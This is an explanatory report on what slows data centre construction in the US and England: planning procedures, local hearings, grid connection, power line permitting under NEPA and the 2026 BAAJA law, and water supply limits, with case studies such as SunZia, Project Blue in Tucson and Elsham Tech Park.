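The order also encouraged construction on federal land. The next day the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres and power stations: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It planned to invite private companies to develop them. These sites are large and have a long industrial history, and local zoning has much less force on federal land. But a federal lease can trigger the environmental review that a private site avoids, and some of the land may need checks for contamination from nuclear work. Developers still need enough power and water at the site.

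Since January 2026, developers in England have been able to ask for ministers, rather than the local council, to decide on a large data centre. The proposal then enters the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure, which also handles power stations and major roads. Planning inspectors examine it for up to six months, and they and the ministers then have up to six more to reach a decision. Including initial checks, the process takes around 16 months from application. Preparation beforehand can take more than a year.

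A council is supposed to decide a major application within 13 weeks, or 16 if it needs a full environmental assessment, but many decisions take longer. The national route is therefore slower than a council that meets its deadline. It is more useful where a council is likely to refuse. It is also more useful where the developer needs powers to buy land or build a power line, because a single consent can cover these as well as the data centre.

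Ministers can also overrule a council on appeal, but they must follow environmental law. In July 2025 they approved a 90 MW data centre at Iver, west of London, which Buckinghamshire Council had refused. They did not require a full environmental assessment. The campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan challenged the decision, and in January 2026 the government conceded that the court should quash the approval because ministers had relied on environmental measures that the permission did not make binding. An assessment might have taken several months, but because of the mistake the developer still lacked a secure permission six months after the approval.

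### Would fewer hearings save time?

Developers have good reason to dislike hearings, because a single hostile meeting can undo a year of work and council members may vote against a sound project to keep their seats. Opponents of faster approval argue that people who can't object at a hearing will go to court, vote out the council or demand a moratorium.

A case in Virginia partly supports that reply. In December 2023 Prince William County rezoned about 2,100 acres for data centres. In August 2025 a judge voided the decision because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. Advertising the hearing again would have taken a few weeks, but the error put 20 months of work at risk.

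In April 2024, the board in Peculiar, Missouri, quickly approved a rezoning for a $1.5 billion data centre by 6 votes to 0. Six months later, after anger over a non-disclosure agreement between the developer, the city and an unnamed user, the board removed data centres from its zoning code, so the developer couldn't use the approval.

These cases show the cost of breaking notice rules or hiding information, but they don't show that extra hearings make construction faster. Gutierrez looked only at projects that opponents stopped or stalled, so the study doesn't count those that went ahead quietly without a hearing. Loudoun County's by-right zoning let companies build for many years before residents' complaints helped end it. Hearings can also prolong a dispute. In San Marcos, Texas, the planning commission rejected a data centre in March 2025, and a council vote in August fell short of the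 majority it needed. The developer returned with stricter limits on water use, but the council rejected the project in February 2026 after more than 130 public comments.

A county could instead hold its main hearings when it chooses the districts for data centres and sets limits on noise, height and water use. Developers who met those limits could then build by right. Residents would still have a say, and they could challenge the rules in court before anyone had spent money on a building. But few people attend a hearing about a zoning code when no project threatens their own street, so some would still feel ignored. Many of the current pauses give officials time to write such rules, and a short pause may save time later if it ends with clear standards.

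### Are permits the main obstacle?

Most of the available evidence suggests that electricity is a bigger obstacle than permits. Business Report calls access to power the biggest obstacle and lists permits and moratoriums among the others. Developers were still looking for power for about 600 GW of proposed US data centres, and had signed construction or supply agreements with utilities for only 183 GW. CIO Dive (2026) reports that developers turned from new projects to existing ones in late 2025, which Wood Mackenzie blamed on limits in connection queues.

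Project records show a similar pattern, though they rarely isolate the effect of permits. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, tracked 140 data centres due to open in 2026 and expected 30 to 50 per cent of them to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm attributed the delays to power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. According to Latitude Media (2026), a large data centre typically takes more than a year to get power after it has its permits, so a developer with every approval may have a finished building and no electricity. A developer quoted by Construction Dive said that a data centre also cannot be energised until its electrical equipment is on site.

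SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data on the industry, disputes the claim that half of the year's projects are late. It says such estimates count unfounded announcements as real projects and rest on a misunderstanding of how long construction takes. But its records include at least one serious permitting impasse, at a site that STACK Infrastructure was developing for Oracle. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) also lists local opposition, along with shortages of skilled labour and equipment, as a threat to projects backed by large technology companies.

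Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of planned US data centres at the end of 2025, with about a third, or 80 GW, in active development. Local opposition led to the cancellation of 4.7 GW that year, equal to about 6 per cent of the active total. If each of those developers lost 18 months and had to start again elsewhere, the average permitting delay across all active projects would be roughly one month, compared with the nine months that faster grid procedures might save on a new substation.

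The permit figure is probably higher now. If opponents kept stopping 16 projects a quarter, and these were as large on average as the ones cancelled in 2025, they would stop about 12 GW a year and the average delay would be nearly three months. This estimate excludes projects that opposition delayed without stopping, and those that developers never proposed because they expected a fight. The delay also varies greatly between developers. One who builds by right while waiting for a grid connection may lose no time, but one who is refused after 18 months may also lose a place in the connection queue, since a grid study for one site is of little use at another.

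## Why are power lines and power stations slow to approve, and what does the 2026 US permitting bill change?

A data centre usually needs approval from only one county, but a long power line may need it from dozens of counties, several states and the federal government, and any one of the states can stop it. High-voltage lines in the United States take ten years on average to build, according to *Senate Advances Permitting Overhaul But Roadblocks Loom* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026). Congress has tried to shorten that time with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026.

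### Landowners, states and federal land

A 500-mile line can cross the land of several hundred owners. The developer tries to buy an easement, the right to build and maintain the line, from each of them. If an owner refuses, the developer may be able to take the easement and pay what a court considers fair. But in many states a private developer gets that power only after state regulators approve the line, so if they reject it, the developer can't force unwilling owners to sell.

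State regulators mainly ask whether a line would benefit customers in their own state, and a state in the middle of the route may have to host pylons for little benefit. Missouri's regulators twice rejected Grain Belt Express, a line to carry wind power from Kansas to states further east, before approving it in 2019.

Suppose a power line through states A, B and C costs $3 billion and brings $4.5 billion in benefits, mostly from cheaper power and fewer blackouts (all figures are invented).

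| State | Benefit | Net gain if each state pays $1 billion | Net gain if costs follow benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| B | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | $0.17 billion |
| C | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.83 billion |

If the three states split the cost equally, B's regulators have good reason to refuse, even though the line is worth far more than it costs. If each state pays in proportion to its benefit, all three gain. But the benefits are hard to measure because they depend on forecasts of fuel prices and demand over several decades, and each state can lower its bill by arguing that it will gain little.

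Long power lines in the West usually have to cross federal land, which makes up almost half of the region. To cross it, a developer needs a right-of-way from the Bureau of Land Management or another federal agency, which must first review the environmental effects under NEPA.

Power stations are usually simpler to approve than power lines because each occupies one site in one state. A gas plant on private land often needs no NEPA review. It needs the state's approval and an air permit, which can take a year or more, but the developer may wait about five years for a turbine anyway. The pipeline that supplies the plant can be harder to approve, since a pipeline that crosses state lines needs FERC's permission. Plumer and Diaz report in *Congress Passes Sweeping Bill to Speed Up Pipelines, Power Lines and Mines* (2026) that one 303-mile gas pipeline through Virginia and West Virginia took a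 decade.

### SunZia, from proposal to power

The 550-mile SunZia line can carry about 3,000 MW from a wind farm in New Mexico to Arizona, for customers there and in California.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Developers propose the line |
| 2008 | They apply to cross federal land |
| 2013 | The Bureau of Land Management publishes its environmental impact statement |
| 2015 | The bureau approves the route |
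| 2016 | Arizona's regulators approve the line |
| 2018 | New Mexico's regulators reject it |
| 2020 | The developers ask the bureau to approve a changed route |
| 2022 | New Mexico's regulators approve the line |
| 2023 | The bureau approves the changed route, and construction begins |
| 2024 | Two tribes and two conservation groups sue, and a judge refuses to halt construction |
| 2025 | An appeals court revives the lawsuit |
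| 2026 | The line delivers power |

SunZia's developers spent about 17 years getting permission for the project and about three building it. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, one of BAAJA's four main negotiators, has used it as a leading example of what is wrong with the old system (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*).

Some of those 17 years were spent protecting military tests. The original route ran close to the White Sands Missile Range, and the developers changed it partly because the military objected that the line would interfere with its tests. The change affected only part of the line, but the second federal review still took three years. An earlier agreement with the military might have made that review unnecessary. The developers also needed time to find customers and money.

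### How a NEPA review works

Under NEPA an agency may still approve a harmful project, provided that it has considered the harm properly.

The agency first checks whether the project belongs to a class it has already found to have no significant effects. If so, the project gets a categorical exclusion and needs little further study. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment. The assessment ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to write a full environmental impact statement. For the full statement, the agency asks the public what to study, publishes a draft that compares alternatives, takes comments, publishes a final version and then issues its decision.

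| Level of review | Time |
|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Days to a few months |
| Environmental assessment | Deadline of 1 year since 2023 |
| Environmental impact statement | 4.5 years on average for those finished in 2010–2018; deadline of 2 years since 2023 |

The average of 4.5 years comes from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which has since reported that the median fell to a little over two years by 2024. Agencies use exclusions for about 95 per cent of their decisions and write full statements for less than 1 per cent, but those statements cover many of the largest power lines and pipelines.

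Opponents who think the agency missed something can sue, and until BAAJA they generally had up to six years to do so. If the court agreed, it could cancel the permit until the agency redid the work. Agencies therefore had a reason to write very long statements that covered every objection a judge might take seriously.

The Supreme Court weakened that incentive in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approved it had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It ruled that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, that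 judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to include, and that a flaw in a statement doesn't by itself require a court to cancel the approval.

An agency reviewing a power line for data centres can therefore leave out the emissions of power stations that might later connect to it. Courts had become less likely to overturn reviews before Congress passed BAAJA, so the law will probably save less time than SunZia's history suggests.

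### How often NEPA causes the delay

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2023), by Bennon and Wilson of Stanford University, examined 355 such projects that had completed full impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 31 per cent of the transmission lines and 64 per cent of the solar projects.

In *Permitting Reform's False Choice* (2024), the legal scholar David Adelman found that fewer than 5 per cent of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 had needed a full federal review. Most were on private land. This is compatible with Bennon and Wilson's finding, because they counted only projects that had gone through the longest form of review. Adelman's figure may understate the problem, because it leaves out projects that developers abandoned or never proposed for fear of a review.

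Agencies won about 80 per cent of the NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022, according to *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours permitting reform. An average of 4.2 years passed between the permit or review and the resolution of the case. A lender may refuse to finance a line for much of that time, even if the agency will probably win.

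NEPA is a serious obstacle for a small number of important projects, especially long power lines and pipelines on federal land. It explains little of the wait for a new substation on private land. Reviews can also run long for reasons other than NEPA, such as when a developer pauses one to redesign the project or look for customers.

### Votes and starting dates

The Senate passed BAAJA on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, with 14 Democrats in favour (Portuondo and Cruz, 2026, *Senate passes landmark permitting deal*). Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon blocked a set of amendment votes because colleagues would not agree to vote on a ban on data centres on public land. The House passed the bill on 1 December by 249 votes to 176. Plumer and Diaz report that 46 Democrats voted for it and 165 against, while all but 11 of the Republicans present supported it. President Trump signed it two days later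 (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*).

A federal law takes effect when the president signs it unless its text gives another date. The limits on what courts may do can therefore have an effect quickly, but most of the changes to grid planning depend on rules that FERC has yet to write.

### Reviews, lawsuits and permits

BAAJA narrows what agencies must study under NEPA, sets tighter deadlines and adds exclusions. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, lists exclusions for upgrades to existing gas pipelines and for reconductoring, which means restringing an existing power line with better cable.

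Reconductoring, which means replacing the cables on existing towers, could help data centres sooner than any new line. Some modern cables carry about twice as much power as the ones they replace. If the grid company in the earlier two-line example restrung both lines to carry 1,000 MW each instead of 500, the room for new firm service would rise from 100 to 600 MW. The 300 MW data centre would then fit without a third line, if the substations could also handle the extra power. The work often takes 18 months to three years, partly because crews must switch off one line at a time.

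St. John cites a 2024 report by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab that found widespread reconductoring could quadruple the pace at which the grid adds capacity by 2035. The new exclusion will produce only part of that gain, because lines that cross only private land often needed no NEPA review anyway, and many utilities have been slow to restring lines for other reasons, such as the cost of the cable.

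The time limit for lawsuits also changes, and opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). A developer could wait that long before ordering equipment, but few could wait six years.

Courts also can no longer halt a project because its review was inadequate. They can only order the agency to update the review while construction continues. Plumer and Diaz consider this the most notable change. It would prevent a gas pipeline for a data centre's power station from sitting half-built for a year while officials rewrite a chapter of the review. But an update may come too late to change anything, for example if it shows that another route would have avoided a burial site after the line has already been built.

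Presidents of both parties have interfered with projects that an earlier administration approved. Joe Biden revoked the permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline in 2021, and the Trump administration ordered work to stop on two offshore wind farms in 2025. BAAJA also makes many federal permits and decisions irreversible, with narrow exceptions. For a company that signs a 15-year contract to supply a data centre, this reduces the risk that a new president will close its power station or pipeline.

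The environmental law group Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) points out that none of the exceptions covers a permit that a later administration concludes was illegal when issued. Several of the amended laws also bar agencies from considering new scientific evidence. Developers need protection from a change of president much more than from evidence that their projects are dangerous, so Congress could have given them most of the same security with a narrower rule.

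### Water, wildlife and historic sites

The Army Corps of Engineers uses general permits, known as nationwide permits, for routine power line crossings under the Clean Water Act. A lawsuit over one project can disrupt many others that rely on these permits. In April 2020, a Montana judge hearing a case about the Keystone XL pipeline suspended a nationwide permit that power lines also used, then restored it for power lines about four weeks later.

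BAAJA gives nationwide permits more legal certainty and limits court review of Clean Water Act decisions, according to *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the law. This should reduce the risk of a repeat of 2020 for power lines with many small stream crossings. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a summary by ClearPath Action, another supporter, adds that developers will no longer have to fear "retroactive vetoes". The Environmental Protection Agency has been able to veto a wetland permit even after the Corps issued it.

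The day before Trump signed BAAJA, the agency released a separate rule that sharply limits how far states can use the Clean Water Act to oversee pipelines and other energy projects (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). The rule could speed up gas supply to data centres, but some of the time saved would come from weaker protection of rivers, because states can examine fewer of a project's effects on them. A later administration could repeal the rule more easily than Congress could amend BAAJA.

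BAAJA also lets states take over some of the federal government's work on endangered species, and it gives agencies more control over reviews of historic sites. The change to historic site reviews matters most to Native American tribes, because those reviews are often their best chance to influence a route.

### Planning and paying for lines between regions

FERC's Order 1920 of May 2024 requires utilities to plan transmission for the long term within their own regions. Neighbouring regions had to exchange information but didn't have to produce a joint plan. BAAJA extends this planning duty to lines that connect regions.

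Such lines can reduce the need for new power stations. If one region is short of power on a hot afternoon while its neighbour has 1,000 MW to spare, a line between them could supply three 300 MW data centres. The line doesn't help if the same heatwave leaves both regions short, so planners have to check how often the two run short at the same time.

In *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks* (2026), DiGangi quotes Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, who thinks the cost-sharing provisions are probably the most important part of the bill. The earlier example of three states supports that view, because dividing costs fairly can turn an opponent into a supporter. States would still argue over how much each benefits, but a federal formula would give someone the power to settle the dispute.

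### Federal power to approve a line

Since 2005, FERC has had limited power to approve lines that states have not approved. Court decisions soon weakened that power, and by the end of 2025 FERC had not used it to approve any lines.

*Congress notched the permitting reform win* (Camacho and Tamborrino, 2026) reports that BAAJA removes the need for advance approval from the Energy Department. FERC can permit an interstate line it considers "necessary in the national interest" and decide how to divide the cost. According to St. John, a developer can go to FERC if a state has not ruled on the line after a year.

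With a one-year limit, SunZia's developers would not have had to wait for New Mexico's second decision, but they would still have needed federal approval for the new route. FERC also has to study a line before approving it, and landowners can challenge the decision in court.

The new federal permitting authority may work mainly as a threat. Matthew Christiansen, a former general counsel of FERC, expects utilities to build more ambitious lines themselves to keep out competitors with federal permits. Devin Hartman, who heads the think tank Lighthouse Energy Institute, expects state regulators to approve projects sooner so that FERC doesn't choose a different route. If both are right, the number of federal permits will understate the law's effect.

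### The queue for new power stations

Engineers still do much of the work on connection studies for new power stations by hand. BAAJA requires FERC to write one rule on automating these studies and another that makes utilities consider technology to get more capacity out of existing lines.

Suppose a solar farm waits 50 months for approval, including 18 months of studies, and automation cuts the studies to six months. The wait falls by 24 per cent, to 38 months. Cheaper and faster studies would also make restudies less harmful when another project withdraws. But speculative developers might file even more applications if they could get an answer quickly.

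### Do the gains justify weaker review?

Supporters and opponents of BAAJA agree on more than their campaigns suggest. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that opposed the bill, called its transmission provisions "strong and necessary". NRDC's modelling found that they would bring "real but modest" climate benefits, St. John reports. Studies by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, Rhodium Group and Resources for the Future found that the bill would lower energy costs and, eventually, emissions. NRDC objects that the new wires may carry power from fossil fuels, and that the concessions made to get them were too great.

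Michael Gerrard, who directs a centre for climate law at Columbia University, says the law "pulls the teeth from NEPA". Supporters reply that projects must still obey laws that limit pollution directly, such as the Clean Air Act. That is a good answer where such a law exists, but a weaker one for harms that no other law limits, such as the loss of a landscape, because the public study was most of the protection against them.

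Many tribes say that BAAJA weakens the government's duty to consult them about culturally important places. The Institute for Progress replies that the bill makes consultation on historic sites an explicit legal requirement. But it also limits court review of those decisions, and a right to consultation is less useful if nobody can enforce it in time. In the SunZia case, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and the Tohono O'odham Nation argued that officials had failed to consult them properly about Arizona's San Pedro Valley. Much of the line had been built there by the time the appeals court revived their claim. Earlier consultation would have protected the tribes better than a late lawsuit, but BAAJA's emphasis on speed makes early consultation harder.

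Democrats also doubted whether the Trump administration would use the law to approve wind and solar power. The administration had blocked many such projects and cancelled offshore wind leases. During the negotiations, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island asked for more clarity on what its promised "return to regular order" would mean for wind and solar (Portuondo and Cruz, 2026, *Senate negotiators reach deal on permitting text*). After the House vote, Jarrod Agen, a White House energy official, said the administration would follow the language of the law (Kimball, 2026, *Trump administration signals it will stop blocking renewable energy*). Jason Grumet, head of the American Clean Power Association, a renewable energy lobby group, argues that a major purpose of the law is to limit the administration's ability to create obstacles.

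The law gives developers some means of enforcing that promise, including deadlines and new rights to sue. These work best against an agency that refuses to decide. An unwilling agency can still reject a wind farm and give a plausible reason, and the law's protection for issued permits doesn't help a project that never gets one. This matters for data centres because solar farms and batteries can supply power without scarce gas turbines. The first year of decisions on projects the administration had held up should show whether its policy has changed.

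Critics of BAAJA will get a chance to revise it when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Portuondo, Acharya and Davidson (2026), in *Permitting reform is headed to Trump. The fight's just begun*, report that these critics want "corrections" on tribal consultation and on the limits to lawsuits. Trump could veto any revision, so large changes before 2029 are unlikely without a compromise.

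### Can FERC write the rules in time?

BAAJA directs FERC to write at least eight rules. Camacho and Tamborrino report that FERC has three months to propose a rule on what data centres pay and another year to finish it. It has one year to act on automated studies, technology for existing lines and a process for states to refer utilities for federal enforcement. By comparison, FERC took almost three years to complete Order 1920.

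FERC has around 1,500 employees, after losing more than 10 per cent of its staff in 2025. The same lawyers and engineers must also handle the six regional cases on large loads that it opened in June 2026. Christiansen calls the new assignment the largest workload FERC has ever had. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, says the commission "is poised to deliver efficient, transparent decisions", but she did not say in her statement whether it has enough staff.

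A rushed rule could easily cause more delay than it prevents. If FERC divides the cost of a line without good evidence, a utility can ask a court to overturn the decision, and developers may wait until the case is over. Even a sound rule takes time to work, because regional operators must file their own plans and FERC must approve them.

The following dates are rough estimates. They assume that FERC meets its deadlines and that no court blocks its rules.

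| Change | When it could first help a new data centre |
|---|---|
| Limits on lawsuits over approved pipelines and lines | 2027 |
| Restringing of existing lines | 2028 to 2030 |
| Automated studies for power stations | About 2030 |
| Federal permit for a line already stuck in one state | Early 2030s |
| Newly planned line between regions | Mid-2030s or later |

A developer that wants to open a data centre in 2029 will therefore get little from BAAJA's most ambitious provisions, and would gain more from a restrung line or a gas pipeline that no longer faces a long lawsuit. The lines between regions could matter much more in the 2030s, but only if courts uphold FERC's rules and utilities can fund the lines.

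## How do water supplies and water rules constrain data centres?

Few towns can bring in water from several states away, as grid companies can with electricity. A data centre therefore depends on the local river, aquifer or reservoir, and on the works that treat the water and pipe it to the site. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres' demands on public water systems, counts roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, compared with about 3,000 power utilities. Most of these water systems are small. BAAJA eases some federal permits under the Clean Water Act, but states and local utilities still make most of the decisions about who gets water.

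### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which a data centre removes in two stages. First, air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips. The liquid usually circulates in a closed loop of sealed pipe, so very little escapes. Other equipment then releases the heat outdoors, which can use a great deal of water.

With evaporative cooling, a cooling tower evaporates some of its water. Each litre absorbs about 0.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so removing the heat from 1 kWh of computing takes about 1.5 litres. With dry cooling, fans blow outside air past pipes, much as in a car radiator. This evaporates no water, but on hot days the site may also need chillers (large refrigeration machines). Many newer data centres use dry coolers for most of the year and add evaporation only in hot weather.

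Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, but the term can mislead because it usually describes only the first stage of cooling, in which the same water recirculates past the servers. Bean (2026), in *Water and Datacenters*, a presentation to New Mexico legislators, warns that closed-loop cooling doesn't necessarily mean low water use. One data centre under construction in Indiana will recirculate its water this way but still has 30 million litres a day reserved, mainly for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

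Evaporative cooling saves electricity when the grid is under the most strain. According to Han and colleagues, technology companies told regulators and the public that it cuts a data centre's electricity demand by 25 to 35 per cent, especially in summer. If the 300 MW example site could run 270 MW of computers with evaporative cooling, then on those figures the same grid connection would support only about 175 to 200 MW with dry cooling on the hottest afternoon. However, the companies had an interest in defending their water use, and AI chips that can run with warmer coolant should narrow the gap. The difference is also smaller over a whole year. One company's mostly dry-cooled site in Nevada used 6 to 10 per cent more energy per unit of computing than its evaporatively cooled site there.

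### Why the hottest day matters most

Consumptive use means water that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return to the local source. Data centres consume about 75 per cent of the water they take. The average for users of US public water systems is about 12 per cent, because most household water goes down the drain and back to a river. Engineers measure a site's water efficiency by its water usage effectiveness, the litres it consumes for each kilowatt-hour its computers use.

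Water usage effectiveness ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour among 12 large US operators in 2024. *Water for Technology* (McCabe, 2026), a presentation at a University of Arizona conference, gives an industry average of 1.8 for evaporative cooling.

A site with 100 MW of computing uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. If it uses 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour, it needs 2.4 million litres a day, about as much as 17,000 people use at home in south-east England. It needs much more on the hottest day. The table compares three designs, using ratios that Han and colleagues derived from sites in Arizona, Oregon and Virginia.

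| Cooling for 100 MW of computing | Average day | Hottest day |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers all year | 2.4 million litres | About 5.3 million litres |
| Dry cooling with evaporation on hot days | 0.3 million litres | About 2.8 million litres |
| Dry cooling only | Almost none | Almost none |

The second design uses 86 per cent less water than the first over a year, but it still needs more than half as much pipe and treatment capacity. These figures cover only the water consumed, so the utility would have to deliver about a third more.

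Water companies, like grid companies, have to build for the day of highest demand. Plans for an AI data centre in Wisconsin call for 2.6 million litres a day of water capacity, although average use would be only 87,000 litres. The centre is expected to need water for cooling for no more than 480 hours a year. The town must reserve the full capacity all year, so it cannot promise the unused part to a factory or a housing estate.

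Water systems often have little spare capacity. In the latest national survey, from 2006, the average US system serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people could treat only 3.2 million litres a day more than its customers needed at peak. Han and colleagues doubt that this margin has grown much since, because utilities usually expand in step with population. Storage tanks help for a few hours or days. The second design in the table would use an Olympic swimming pool's worth of water in about a day, so a tank large enough for a month-long heatwave would be impractical on most sites.

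### Water rights, service and sewage

A developer that wants to pump its own water needs a legal entitlement, called a water right in the United States and an abstraction licence in England. In most western states, holders of older rights get their water first in a drought, so a newcomer may have to buy an old right from a farmer. Most data centre companies avoid this by using municipal systems, which supply 97 per cent of US data centres' water, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), a paper that calls for stricter rules.

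A developer that relies on a utility needs a service commitment instead. The California Water Association's *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water* explains that its member companies first check the long-term supply and their capacity to treat and deliver the water, and that any new works must be ready before service begins. A utility may refuse even if its works seldom run at full capacity, because it has already promised the spare capacity to other customers. British water companies can also refuse to supply a data centre if doing so would require unreasonable spending or endanger household supplies, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2025).

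A data centre must also dispose of its waste water. Evaporation leaves salts behind in a cooling tower, so the operator regularly drains some of the water, usually into a public sewer. The Indiana data centre reserved 15 million litres a day of sewage capacity alongside its 30 million litres of supply. In England, a water company can refuse a sewer connection even after the developer has planning permission, according to a law firm's briefing, *Data centres in Britain have a water problem* (Stollard, 2026). Stollard adds that rules on abstraction, environmental assessment and protected habitats apply separately, so a site can satisfy two and fail the third.

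Getting approval for a water supply usually takes less time than building it. Arizona approved two wells for a data centre about five months after the city of Tucson refused to supply it. The Indiana district's new supply and sewage works will take about six years. Finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years or more, though part of that time is spent on permits. One Oregon town wants to enlarge a reservoir on federal land, which would require a federal environmental review. It has considered asking for ownership of the land to avoid the review.

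### Tucson and Project Blue

Project Blue is a 290-acre data centre campus near Tucson, Arizona. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, first planned to cool it with drinking water for up to two years and then with reclaimed water (treated sewage) from an 18-mile pipeline. Beale Infrastructure (2025) promised more than $100 million for the pipeline and said Project Blue and a second site would together take 6 per cent of the city's reclaimed water. The plan depended on Tucson annexing the land, but the city council voted unanimously against annexation in August 2025.

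Beale switched to dry cooling the next month. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Beale did not ask for a larger power supply, so cooling would use more of the electricity and leave less for computing. Amazon, the expected user, left because it found the new design "unacceptable", according to Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward*.

The campus will now use groundwater. According to a later article in the Arizona Daily Star, Beale expects to pump 57,000 to 76,000 litres a day for kitchens, bathrooms and fire safety, plus 4 to 11 million litres to fill the cooling loop. Its state permits allow more than four times the expected daily use. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that contractors have drilled the wells and that the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028.

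Tucson's council made a political choice about who should get the city's water, and a faster procedure would not have changed it. Water is scarce there, but scarcity alone doesn't explain the refusal, since the project would have taken a small share of the reclaimed water and the developer had offered to pay for the missing pipeline. Oddly, the refusal means the campus will draw on groundwater instead of treated sewage, though it will use much less water.

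### An English site with permission but little water

Elsham Tech Park is a large AI data centre campus planned in North Lincolnshire, in the driest part of England. In July 2025 the local water supplier, Anglian Water, asked the council to oppose it because water was limited and the project risked overloading the sewers (Lepone (2025), *Council hit with concerns about AI data centre proposals*). Anglian Water's limit was 20,000 litres per building per day, according to *Drinking water and data centres* (2025), in which the campaign group Foxglove describes its own objection to the project. At 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, that is enough for only 0.8 MW of computing per building.

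*Planning permission granted for North Lincolnshire AI data centre* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that the council granted outline permission in March 2026. The permission does not oblige Anglian Water to provide more water. In slides for local planners, the company states that it is declining all requests above 20,000 litres a day for non-domestic use across its region. The developer would therefore have to use dry cooling or find another source. The supply problem at Elsham comes from a scarcity of water, while larger sewers and treatment works could solve the sewage problem.

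Water companies have no legal right to be consulted on most English planning applications, so a developer may learn of a shortage only after getting permission. In May 2026, a House of Lords committee proposed giving them this right for major projects. The UK Government (2026) rejected the idea in July, arguing that councils can already ask for advice and that water capacity is better settled in local and regional plans. Anglian did object to Elsham in good time, even though it had no right to be consulted. For other projects, though, an early answer from the water company would probably save far more time than the extra consultation would take.

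### Demand missing from the forecasts

English water companies also struggle to build ahead of demand. Faversham House's *AI boom risks running Britain dry* (2026) reports that they must plan new reservoirs and other supplies within official forecasts, which leave out data centres. Affinity Water, which serves much of the area around London, told MPs that its region has about 125 data centres proposed or under construction. The company calculates that it could spare 7.68 million litres a day for all of them between 2025 and 2030, an average of about 61,000 litres each, but one developer asked for 21 million litres a day.

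Affinity turns down a request at the first stage if it exceeds the supply left in that part of the network, to protect the company's reserve for droughts and breakdowns. Leaving data centres out of the forecasts protects nobody and is a fairly clear case of regulatory inefficiency. To include them, forecasters would need a way to tell which projects are serious, because speculative requests could lead customers to pay for an unneeded reservoir.

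### Treatment works and disputed rights

In Newton County, Georgia, a data centre developer asked in 2025 for about 23 million litres of water a day, more than the county's existing waterworks could provide. A representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". The county was already heading for a water deficit by 2030, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects* (Horwitt and Raffensperger, 2026). The immediate obstacle was the capacity of the waterworks, but expanding them would help only if the county could also find enough water to treat.

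The Indiana data centre has its water allocation but may be unable to run at full capacity until the new works open in 2031, so a quicker permit would do little for it now. In California, by contrast, the dispute is about a legal right to water. Fadilpasic (2026), in *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling*, reports that a developer is suing a public utility district and hopes to combine the water rights of several plots of farmland. If the developer wins, it may not need a new source, but some of the region's farm water would go to the data centre.

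### Disclosure, reclaimed water and dry cooling

Requiring data centres to disclose their water use is the cheapest remedy. When Foxglove and The Times asked in 2025, about half of Britain's water companies could not say how much water they supplied to data centres. Utah's House Bill 76 requires developers to state their expected use before they build and report their actual use each year. Two California bills described by Bean, AB 2619 and AB 2469, also cover the highest daily use. Utilities need that figure to size their pipes, and an annual total can hide it.

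Cooling data centres with reclaimed water can spare drinking supplies. Anglian Water has suggested using treated sewage, according to the BBC's *'Cool data centres with treated sewage'*, and the British government plans a law to make it easier for businesses to reuse water. But the site needs a separate pipe, which may take years to build. In dry regions, the treated sewage may already refill a river or aquifer that other people depend on, and a cooling tower would evaporate most of it.

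Colorado's legislature considered a limit of 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2026 but did not pass it. An annual limit like this protects a scarce water source better than it protects a small treatment works, which has to meet demand on the hottest day. The second design in the earlier table averages only 0.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, so it would easily meet the limit and still need 2.8 million litres on that day. For a town short of capacity, it is better to target peak use, as West Des Moines, Iowa, did in 2022. Its water utility said it would consider new data centre projects only if they significantly reduced their peak use.

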